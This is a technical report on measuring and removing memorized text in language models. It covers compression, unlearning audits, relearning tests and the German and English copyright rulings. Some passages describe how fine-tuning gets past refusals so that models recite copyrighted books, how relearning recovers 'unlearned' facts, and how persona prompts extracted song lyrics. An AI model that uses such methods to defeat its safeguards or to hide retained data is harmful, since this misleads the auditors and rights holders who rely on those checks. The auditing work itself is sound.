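On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the edited model scored 64.8% from memory, down from 78.0% before the edit. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, the score fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%, so the model could still use a fact in the prompt that it could no longer recall. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, as the theory predicts. It fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies, but changed by only a few points for the largest cities of countries.

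The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many sums as separate facts, or exact calculation may be a real skill that relies on directions few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, so damage to a skill doesn't show that the model had only memorized it.

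Curvature may not be essential for suppressing recitation either. A simpler edit, which dropped the smallest singular values of the matrices in one layer, left 3.0% of the recitations intact and did slightly less damage to ordinary prediction. Several kinds of removal seem to disrupt recitation easily.

Much of the memorized information also remains. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," the edited model continued with "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". This fails an exact-match test because of the added "London", but it is clearly J. K. Rowling's sentence. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average run of correct tokens rose from 6.6 to 13.3. They don't claim to have removed the memorized texts completely. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) adds that such edits can't delete selected information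 precisely enough for unlearning.

### Removing attention heads and rounding weights

Other ways of shrinking a model also test what it needs, if the tester scores recitation and general ability separately. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* learns an on-off switch for each attention head and turns off as many heads as possible without making a chosen benchmark harder to predict. In Pythia 6.9B, this removed 374 of 1,024 heads. The number of training sequences the model could recite from a 32-token prompt fell from 20,000 to 3,500, while its perplexity on Wikipedia articles improved slightly, from 6.90 to 6.73. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the codelength per token, so lower is better.) Removing 374 heads at random cut recitation almost as much, to 4,751 sequences, but raised perplexity to 17.20.

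So the choice of heads strongly affects general ability but has little effect on recitation. However, perplexity was measured on the same benchmark that guided the choice of heads, though on different articles. The result shows that a model can predict Wikipedia articles without most of its recitations, but rare facts and arithmetic might still have suffered, as they did under the curvature edit.

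In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) rounded the weights of three Pythia models and tested them on sequences they were known to have memorized. Rounding to 8 bits preserved at least 97% of the recitations, but the effects of rounding to 4 bits varied widely among the three models.

| Model | Recitations that survived at 4 bits | Extra bits per token for ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 39% | 0.50 |
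| Pythia 410M | 27% | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1B | 72% | 0.06 |

Sasi concludes that the share of recitations that survives rounding grows with model size. Three models are not enough to establish this, especially since the middle-sized one had the smallest share. The result for the largest model is still a good reason not to rely on rounding to remove memorized text.

Sasi also concludes that rounding harms memorization more than general ability, but this may be partly an effect of the scoring. A recitation counts only if all 32 tokens are right, so if rounding made each token fail just 1% of the time, 28% of recitations would fail, which is the loss Sasi found in the largest model. Partial scores help to show whether the loss is more than occasional wrong tokens. In the smaller models it clearly was, since the average correct opening in the 410M model shrank from about 28 tokens to 12. The curvature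 edit also caused more than occasional errors, since only 8.8% of the continuations were at least three-quarters right afterwards.

### Discarding part of the key-value cache

To test the record of the context, the auditor removes detail from the key-value cache, as developers already do to save memory. In a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each layer, the cache for a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 13 gigabytes.

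Some compression methods store each number with fewer bits. Others evict tokens, meaning they delete those tokens' vectors. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while other methods keep the tokens that have received the most attention. The model can't look up an evicted token again, although the vectors of later tokens may still carry some information about it.

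Models can do surprisingly well on reasoning tasks with an incomplete cache. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Methods that evict tokens based on attention did very well on a range of tasks and sometimes beat the full cache. But when the cache was very small, the models sometimes wrote longer reasoning, which offset part of the saving. An auditor who records only the final answers would miss this extra reasoning.

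Instructions are more vulnerable. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) applied StreamingLLM to 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Models stopped following some kinds of instruction at much lower compression than others. Under light compression, models given several instructions almost always followed the one about which language to use, but compliance dropped quickly as compression increased. This makes sense because a model can often recompute a lost intermediate result in a calculation, but nothing else in the context indicates that the user wanted the answer in German.

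*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) uses tasks on both sides of this distinction. In competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, partial clues in the reasoning may be enough to recover the answer. In RULER QA, the model has to combine specific facts scattered through 32,000 tokens of text, much of it irrelevant. The usual setting keeps 256 tokens in the cache, less than 1% of such a context.

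Compressing the cache while a model is reasoning changes both what the model writes and what it can look up. In the main test of the same evaluation, the researchers isolate the second effect by replaying the same written reasoning with different compression methods, so any difference in the answers comes from what each method kept. An auditor can do the same with any saved reasoning, then repeat the test with live compression to see the combined effect.

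### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some language models have a limited memory by design. State space models such as Mamba store what they have read in a fixed-size state, which they update after each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can't copy arbitrarily long text.

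Suppose the model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D and then has to repeat it. Once it has finished reading, its output depends only on its state. If the state can take S different values, the model can produce at most S different outputs, but there are Dᴸ possible strings. So

share of strings copied correctly ≤ S / Dᴸ.

A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state can hold at most 2,050 such tokens. No model with that state can correctly copy more than about one in 42,000 of the possible 2,051-token strings, however large its weights are. Ordinary text is easier to compress. At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for a novel, the same state could hold nearly 10,700 tokens.

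In practice these models fail well before the limit. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models are slightly better at predicting ordinary text than transformers of the same size. The transformer can look up the name in its cache after the question is asked, but Mamba must have stored the number in its state before the question specified whose number was needed.

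The order of the question and the text therefore makes a large difference. In another experiment, models had to find a short sequence of tokens in a longer string and output what came next. On strings longer than those in their training, the fixed-size models did poorly when the sequence came after the string but were perfect when it came first, since they could remember what to look for and ignore everything else. A sparse record is enough if the information needed is known in advance, which is also why Brown's learner could manage with 17 features once the relevant ones were known. An auditor who always puts the question first will overestimate what such a model retains.

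Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrids that give a state space model some way to access earlier input. Developers have since built such hybrids by combining state space layers with a smaller number of attention layers. AI21's Jamba, released in 2024, uses attention in one layer out of eight. The counting argument doesn't apply to Jamba because its attention layers keep a cache that grows with the text, though the cache is much smaller than it would be if every layer used attention. A hybrid still has to learn to use those few layers for exact lookups, so an auditor should run the phone-book test on it too.

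### Noticing what is missing

Even a complete record may not be enough. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the removed lines. The prompt contained both versions, which together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Answers were scored by F1, which penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. If ten lines were removed and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, it scores 67%.

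| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short program that compares the files line by line would solve the task perfectly. The models also did much better when Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter to the poems instead of removing lines. All three models they tested scored about 99.5%.

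The researchers suggest that attention is the cause. A transformer finds information by attending to tokens, and a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something. The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a human reader too.

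The result resembles change blindness, in which people can miss a change even if they have kept a record of the earlier scene. The tester knows that the models had access to the full text of both versions, so the failure must lie in how the models used it. An auditor therefore can't treat a wrong answer about a document as evidence that the document's details are missing from the cache.

These scores come from models of early 2025, and newer models may do much better. Fu and colleagues tried only two prompts and did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation. Reasoning raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by an average of about 8%, but the models wrote roughly 8,000 extra tokens per document.

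### Which tasks need exact detail

A gist or partial record is enough when the model can look up the missing detail in the prompt or work it out again, as it can for many logic puzzles and questions about a supplied page. A task needs exact detail when nothing else determines the answer, as with a quotation, a phone number, the chief executive of a little-known company, or a user's choice of language. Arithmetic can belong to either group, because a model can redo a calculation if it loses part of its working from the cache, but not if its weights have lost the directions used for calculating.

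Benchmarks usually mix these kinds of task, so an average can hide a severe loss. After the curvature edit, OLMo 2 7B's average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, which a developer might accept. But its score fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. The average changed little because scores on most of the other tasks changed by less than 4 points.

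Small changes on a single task can also be due to chance. The score on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2% (the 106% in the earlier table), which is 12 more correct answers out of 250. If the two scores varied independently, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.7 points, so a rise of 4.8 points could be chance. The loss of 57 correct answers in counting objects is too large to be chance.

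Averages can also mislead when choosing between models. On AbsenceBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest average, 22 points above GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 is better at finding lines missing from code. An auditor should pick tasks that match the intended use and report the score and number of questions for each one separately. If a law firm asks mostly for summaries and needs the exact wording of a clause in only 5 questions out of 100, a compressed model can get all 5 wrong and still score 95%.

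## Checking that a text is absent or has been removed

One good positive result is enough to show that a model holds a novel. A company that wants to show that its model doesn't hold the novel, or no longer does, has a harder task, because a failed extraction can have several causes.

| Cause | What the auditor sees | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't trigger recall | Fluent text with different wording | Longer prefixes and other starting points |
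| The model refuses | An apology or a summary | Count refusals separately, and test a version without chat training if one exists |
| A filter blocks the output | An empty or truncated reply | Read the reason the service gives, or get access without the filter |
| The model's record is too weak for the test | Fluent text with different wording | Compare codelengths with matched controls |

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a filter that affected their results. For some books, the service returned an empty reply with the stop reason "RECITATION" and the book's title. Such a reply is probably evidence of recall, since the filter must have found something to block, so an auditor would be mistaken to score it as zero.

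Sampling more times helps only a little. Suppose an auditor samples a 50-token suffix 1,000 times and never gets it. If its probability were 0.3%, 1,000 straight failures would occur only about 5% of the time, so its surprisal is probably above 8.4 bits. But an unmemorized suffix has a surprisal of about 150 bits, on the earlier assumption, and the failures are consistent with any value between 8.4 and 150. Ten times as many attempts would raise the lower figure by only 3.3 bits.

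It also helps to run the same procedure on a text that the model almost certainly retains, such as a common software licence. If the procedure fails to recover that text too, the procedure is at fault, and the negative result is very weak evidence that the text being tested is absent.

### Books that came back after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which all refuse direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. They fine-tuned each model to write prose from plot summaries, then gave it summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 51 of these books, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51.

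They counted the share of a book's words that lay in a matching run of at least five words, in any of 100 outputs per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and no run was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 49% on the 51 books, and 35% on the other 30, for which the fine-tuning data came from the same author. (Only GPT-4o went through the full test beforehand. The other two behaved similarly in preliminary trials.) These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

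| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 444 words |
| *Exhalation* | 4.1% | 34.1% | 19 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* in the earlier tests of unmodified commercial models. It is a different model from GPT-4o, but an auditor should be wary of such zeros.

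Liu and colleagues infer that the books had been in the weights since pretraining, and that fine-tuning let the models recite them again. Their best evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released it both with and without chat training. Coverage reached 92% in the version without chat training, but was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chat version, depending on the book. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami raised coverage to between 50% and 80%, so chat training had evidently suppressed recitation without removing the text.

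Another control is less convincing. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led the models to reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf but not the stories. But the stories also come from SimpleStories, a collection written in simple prose, and training on simple prose may not help a model reproduce Margaret Atwood's. Recent literary fiction absent from the pretraining data would have been a better comparison.

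### Stored text or good guesses

Most of this coverage, which averages 49% across the 51 books, comes from short matches. Runs of five to nine words contain 77% of the covered words, while runs of 50 or more contain only 5.6%.

Some short runs will be coincidences. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models' outputs for one book against an unrelated book, and got 11.1% on average. This baseline is probably too low, because an unrelated book has different characters and events. It also doesn't rule out Cooper and colleagues' objection that the summaries can supply matching words. Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how closely a summary followed the original wording and how long the matches were (all correlations were within 0.09 of zero). But they measured only the longest match for each passage, so this result doesn't show how many of the short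 ones were guesses.

At 3 bits per token, a run of 394 words takes over 1,500 bits to specify, so no model would produce it by luck, even if the summary halved that number. Runs of at least 50 words cover 69% of *Coraline*, so GPT-4o must have stored most of that book. But in *Exhalation* no run exceeds 19 words, so the 34% could be largely guesswork.

### What counts as deletion

People may want a text removed from a model for privacy, copyright or safety reasons. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) distinguish exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the text. Approximate unlearning means adjusting the finished model's weights to reduce the text's influence, which takes far less computation but does not guarantee that the influence is gone.

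*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) traces machine unlearning back to exact schemes such as SISA. SISA divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Developers of large language models normally train one model on all the data, so exact unlearning is rarely practical for them.

Some unlearning methods leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the input, edit the activations while the model runs, or filter the output. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, notes that such methods preserve the model's general ability but may leave the underlying information intact. In this report's terms, they hide a text rather than delete it.

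Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact completely if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

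where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. With two equally likely answers, a perfect record carries 1 bit. If someone could work out such answers from the weights with 90% accuracy, at least 0.53 bits would remain.

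### Five tests of removal

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large model, so auditors rely on tests that approach it from outside. These go roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Ask about the content, or prompt the model to continue the text. A model can pass just by refusing.
2. Rephrase the questions, change their format, or ask in another language. Deeb and Roger cite work by Lynch and colleagues on a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter. A change in the format of the questions was enough to recover some of the information.
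3. Compare the outputs with those of a model retrained without the text. A retrained model still makes ordinary guesses, so this test can also catch excessive suppression. If a passage takes 150 bits in the retrained model and 300 in the unlearned one, the unlearned model is avoiding that passage in particular.
4. Read the activations with a probe, which can detect information that never reaches the output.
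5. Train the model on part of the removed material and test whether the rest comes back.

The third test takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining the model without the text, which approximate unlearning was meant to avoid. Researchers usually run it on small sets of invented facts, which they add by fine-tuning and then try to remove.

### Unlearned and residual knowledge

Goel and colleagues developed a version of the fourth test. Their probes try to read a yes-or-no label, Y, from the activations: does this text belong to the set that the developer wanted removed? Let B be the activations of the original model and U those of the unlearned one. Then

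I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

I(Y; U) = information found only in U + residual knowledge.

Unlearned knowledge is the information about the label that B reveals and U doesn't. Residual knowledge is the information that both reveal. Suppose half the texts are news articles and half are letters, and half of each kind belong to the removed set, so the label carries 1 bit. The original activations (B) reveal the label for every text, but the activations after unlearning (U) reveal it only for news articles. Residual knowledge and unlearned knowledge are then 0.5 bits each.

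To estimate residual knowledge, Goel and colleagues train one simple probe on each model's activations and force the two probes to make the same predictions. This gives a lower bound, because better probes might find more. They tested five unlearning methods on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using invented author profiles from the TOFU benchmark. The table gives the results for Llama. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained model, where 1 is a perfect match.

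| Method | How it works | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the removed texts | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | Also lowers the loss on texts to keep | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | Trains the model to avoid the removed answers | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | A variant of NPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
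| RMU | Disturbs the activations on the removed material | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | Leaves the texts out | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

The last row is a control for differences in style. If the removed profiles had differed from the others in style, a probe could have recognised them in the retrained model too. The probe detected almost nothing there, so the residual knowledge in the other rows comes from training.

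The exact values are less reliable. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the information in the original model, which is the same for all five methods. But the sums range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU, so small differences between methods probably mean little. The bits also measure only information about the label, so a residual of 0.41 bits shows that the model still treats the removed profiles differently from other texts, but not how much of any profile it retains.

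Residual knowledge helps predict whether an attacker can undo the unlearning. Goel and colleagues tried two known attacks and found that residual knowledge correlated with the attacks' success at 0.45 to 0.71. For a membership test, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.51.

They also used the probes to make the unlearned model decline to answer when both probes classified a question as belonging to the removed set. On the RMU version of Llama, this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 without changing any weights. Better agreement with a retrained model's outputs therefore does not show that anything more has been removed from the model.

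### Relearning from other facts

Deeb and Roger introduced the version of the fifth test that starts from independent facts. Earlier researchers had measured how many training steps it took to bring removed knowledge back, but they had no reliable way to tell whether a given number meant recovering hidden knowledge or learning it afresh. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that they don't retrain it on:

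1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split them at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Train the unlearned model on T and ask it about V.
5. Do the same with the original model, and compute

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V.

Training on T can't bring V back if the unlearning method removed the facts, but if the method only taught the model to withhold them, training on T can also make it stop withholding V.

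Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from sets such as the dates of major twentieth-century events and questions about hazardous science. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The dates remained largely recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on other material to 25%.

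Guessing inflates these rates somewhat. With four possible answers, random guessing scores about 25%. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers it to about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Two checks support the method. First, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and trained a model on T that had not been trained on any of them before. Its best score on V was 31.2%, so T contains very little information about V. Second, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays must still have been in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the removed birthdays to 35%, and training on T then raised it to 83%.

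The results were different for the random birthdays, which the model learned in fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35%, not far above guessing, for the other two methods. Benchmarks that add invented facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on a text from pretraining. Goel and colleagues say their results have this limitation too.

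The two audits produced very different results for RMU. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, it left less residual knowledge than the other four approximate methods, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of what it was supposed to remove, even for facts learned in fine-tuning. This is probably because RMU disturbs the activations, which probes read, but leaves much of the information in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models that people can still jailbreak. A low residual score is therefore only weak evidence that unlearning worked, although a high score is good evidence that it failed.

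This also makes it risky for a developer to train a model to do well on an internal audit. *Measure, Don't Optimize* examines whether such audits stay reliable when models are trained this way. It checks the audits' predictions against whether a later relearning attack succeeds, with the attack and the criteria for success fixed in advance.

Relearning tests can also mislead. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not bring V back, even though V was still there. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another. The chapters of a novel aren't independent, because training on half of them teaches the model the characters' names and the author's style, which make the other half easier to predict. For a novel, an auditor could fine-tune on books by other authors, as Liu and colleagues did, because Murakami's novels, for example, can't teach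 a model the wording of *Coraline*.

### Leaving the text out before training

A developer can avoid the problem by filtering the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, describes filtering in its full title as a way to build "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. Fine-tuning can make a model stop withholding information, but it can't recover information the model never learned, so an attacker would have to supply it.

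Filtering has to happen before training, but most deletion requests arrive afterwards. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to respond by filtering the data and repeating pretraining.

A filter that removes exact copies of a passage can still leave near-copies behind, as in the deletion experiment described earlier. Facts are harder to filter than wording. The appendix of *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts for turning a scientific document into a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. Such a rewrite could keep every finding while sharing few long phrases with the original, so a filter that matches phrases would miss it. Filtering also affects only the weights, so a user can still paste the missing document into the context.

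Filtering gives an auditor better evidence of absence than unlearning does, because the auditor can search the training data. If neither the text nor anything close to it is there, the auditor would expect extraction to fail. After approximate unlearning, the auditor knows that the model trained on the text and has to judge from the model's behaviour and activations whether anything is left.

### A model that passes two tests and fails the last

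Suppose a developer has used approximate unlearning to remove a directory of 1,000 people from a model. An auditor asks which of four cities each person lives in, and uses an older model, trained before the directory existed, as a control. For the last test, the auditor trains all three models on 800 of the people. All the scores in the table are invented, and they cover only the other 200 people.

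| Test | Original model | Unlearned model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 90% | 26% | 25% |
| Reworded questions | 88% | 28% | 26% |
| Questions after training on the other 800 people | 92% | 74% | 29% |

On the first two tests, the unlearned model does no better than a model that never saw the directory. On the last test, it scores 45 points higher than the older model, about ten times the standard error of the difference. The recovery rate is 74/92, or 80%, but it drops to 71% if the auditor first subtracts the older model's 29% from both scores.

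The 800 training examples could have given away some of the answers, for instance if relatives live in the same city, but this explains a few points at most, because the older model had the same examples and reached only 29%. The auditor should conclude that the developer has hidden the information rather than removed it. The result doesn't prove that all of it came from the directory, since some of these people's cities may appear elsewhere on the web. The source matters if the request was to delete the directory, but not if the people in it asked the developer to delete where they live.

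The failure is more serious if outsiders can retrain the model. If the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning, anyone with part of the directory could recover much of the rest. If the public can only chat with the model, the first two results matter more, though a prompt the auditor didn't try might still recover some of the directory.

The developer's best remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the directory, if one exists, and repeat the later training without the directory. The auditor should then run the last test again. A score near 29% would be consistent with removal. The same score would be weaker evidence if the developer had instead used another round of approximate unlearning, because the new method might only have hidden the facts in a way that this test can't undo.

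## Reporting the result to a court or a regulator

A judge or regulator usually can't repeat a memorization test, so the auditor has to give enough detail for someone else to check it. Published research doesn't always do this. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises the fine-tuning study by Liu and colleagues. Cooper addressed the study because people planning copyright suits had asked him about citing it. He led several of the book tests described earlier, so he is criticising a rival measure, but his points are specific. With 100 outputs per excerpt, a book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. If a matching five-word phrase occurs six times in the book, one match marks all six places as covered. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is much longer than five words,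 at 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Cooper accepts that the longest matches are real extraction but objects that Liu and colleagues don't report what the experiments cost. The cost matters to any claim that people could use the model instead of buying the book.

### What to put in the report

An auditor should state:

- The model and version, and the dates of the test. For downloaded weights, add the number format, because rounding can change what a model recites.
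- The access. Could the auditor read token probabilities, or only replies? Was web search off, and did the software add instructions of its own?
- The text, including the edition, the passages chosen, and anything left out, such as a foreword.
- The procedure, meaning the prompts, the decoding rule and the score. List the prompts that failed too, and say which choices came before the first result.
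- The controls, how the auditor chose them, and any that the auditor later removed.
- The threshold and the false-positive rate, with the number of texts tested. A comparison with a single later book has no false-positive rate, and the auditor should say so.
- The query budget, which is the number of attempts per passage and what they cost. Count refusals separately.
- The claim, in words no stronger than the test.

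The claim is the easiest part to get wrong. Take the newspaper report from the earlier example, whose 50-token suffix took 30 bits. A positive finding could read:

> We downloaded the weights of Model M, version 2.1, and ran them in 16-bit format on 4 May 2026. We gave the model 50 tokens of the report and computed the probability of the next 50. We fixed this procedure and a false-positive rate of 0.5% before seeing any scores. We used the same procedure to score 999 reports from the same section of the newspaper, all published after the model's training. Four of them scored at least as high (p = 0.005). This took 1,000 runs of the model, and we tried no other text or prompt. We conclude that the model has memorized wording from this passage, possibly from a reprint or a quotation. The chance of sampling the passage is about one in a billion per attempt, so users will not realistically see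 it. We did not test the rest of the report.

As explained earlier, p = 0.005 does not mean there is a 99.5% chance that the model memorized the passage. The auditor should say so at the outset, because a lawyer may want to interpret it that way.

An inconclusive finding about a novel could read:

> On 4 and 5 May 2026 we used Company C's public chat service, which gave its model's name as N, with web search off. The service does not show token probabilities. We asked it to continue 200 passages of the first edition, ten times each, for $40 in total. We had decided in advance that 50 consecutive matching tokens would count as a match. The service refused every request for 60 of the passages. For the other 140, none of the 1,400 replies contained a match. The same kind of prompt recovered a common software licence in nine attempts out of ten. We would probably have found a passage that the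 service produces in a quarter of its replies, but not one that it produces in one reply out of 100. We cannot say whether the model has memorized the novel.

Testing novels the model hadn't seen would have mattered here only if some replies had matched the text. "We found no evidence of memorization" would also be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the novel isn't in the model.

### Song lyrics in Munich

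GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (case 42 O 14139/24) held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court considered the lyrics physically fixed in the models because simple prompts could make the models output them.

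Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a blog post criticizing the judgment, describes how GEMA's lawyers got their evidence. They gave GPT-4 a song's title and asked for the lyrics or the chorus, then for the next verse. For GPT-4o, they set up agents told to act as experts on song lyrics, switched off web search, and repeated the questions from several accounts. The replies contained whole choruses and verses, some mixed with invented lines.

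OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these replies, and that its models hold patterns learned from all the training data rather than particular texts. The court thought the prompts were so simple that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the replies. It declined to decide whether the model stores texts or holds patterns. According to passages quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found it decisive that the model contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, regardless of how memorization works in detail.

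GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court ruled out coincidence because they were long and complex.

This is reasonable by the standards of the earlier tests. A song's title reveals almost none of its lyrics, so prompt leakage is a minor worry, and a long word-for-word match is very unlikely to be luck. However, GEMA had no unseen songs as controls, and the blog post says only that the title prompts "sometimes" worked. These gaps would matter more for a claim about how often ordinary users see lyrics than for the claim that the model holds them.

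The blog's author also reports that ChatGPT later refused to output the lyrics, even when asked to translate the parts of the judgment that quote them. But in that test the lyrics were already in the context, so the refusal shows only that OpenAI had added a safeguard.

Memorization also determined whether OpenAI could rely on the text and data mining exception, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers copying to assemble a training set, but held that it does not cover whole lyrics ending up in the parameters, because that goes beyond analysis.

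The same court applied similar reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports the court's view that a stored work is a copy if a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail. Suno has said it will appeal.

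### Photographs in London

On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court of England and Wales decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped its main copyright claims. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty could not show that any of the training took place in the UK, and that it dropped its claim about the model's output after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question.

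The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that something can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy, and that the model's weights had never contained one.

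This finding rested partly on a comparison of sizes. The weights took up 3.44 gigabytes and the training set about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much. As explained earlier, such a ratio rules out storing every image but not storing a small number of them, and Carlini and colleagues had recovered a training photograph from Stable Diffusion before the trial. The judge accepted that models can memorize, and gave heavily repeated watermarks as an example. However, according to the passages in Taylor Wessing's account, she had no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works in the case.

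### How far the two courts disagree

The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as direct opposites. Taylor Wessing considers the courts' approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to proof. Taylor Wessing's reading fits the record better, although it omits a difference in law.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
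| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in the model? | Is the model an infringing copy? |
| Outputs offered as proof of memorization | Long matches for all nine songs | None |
| Finding | The model contains the lyrics | The model has never contained the photographs |

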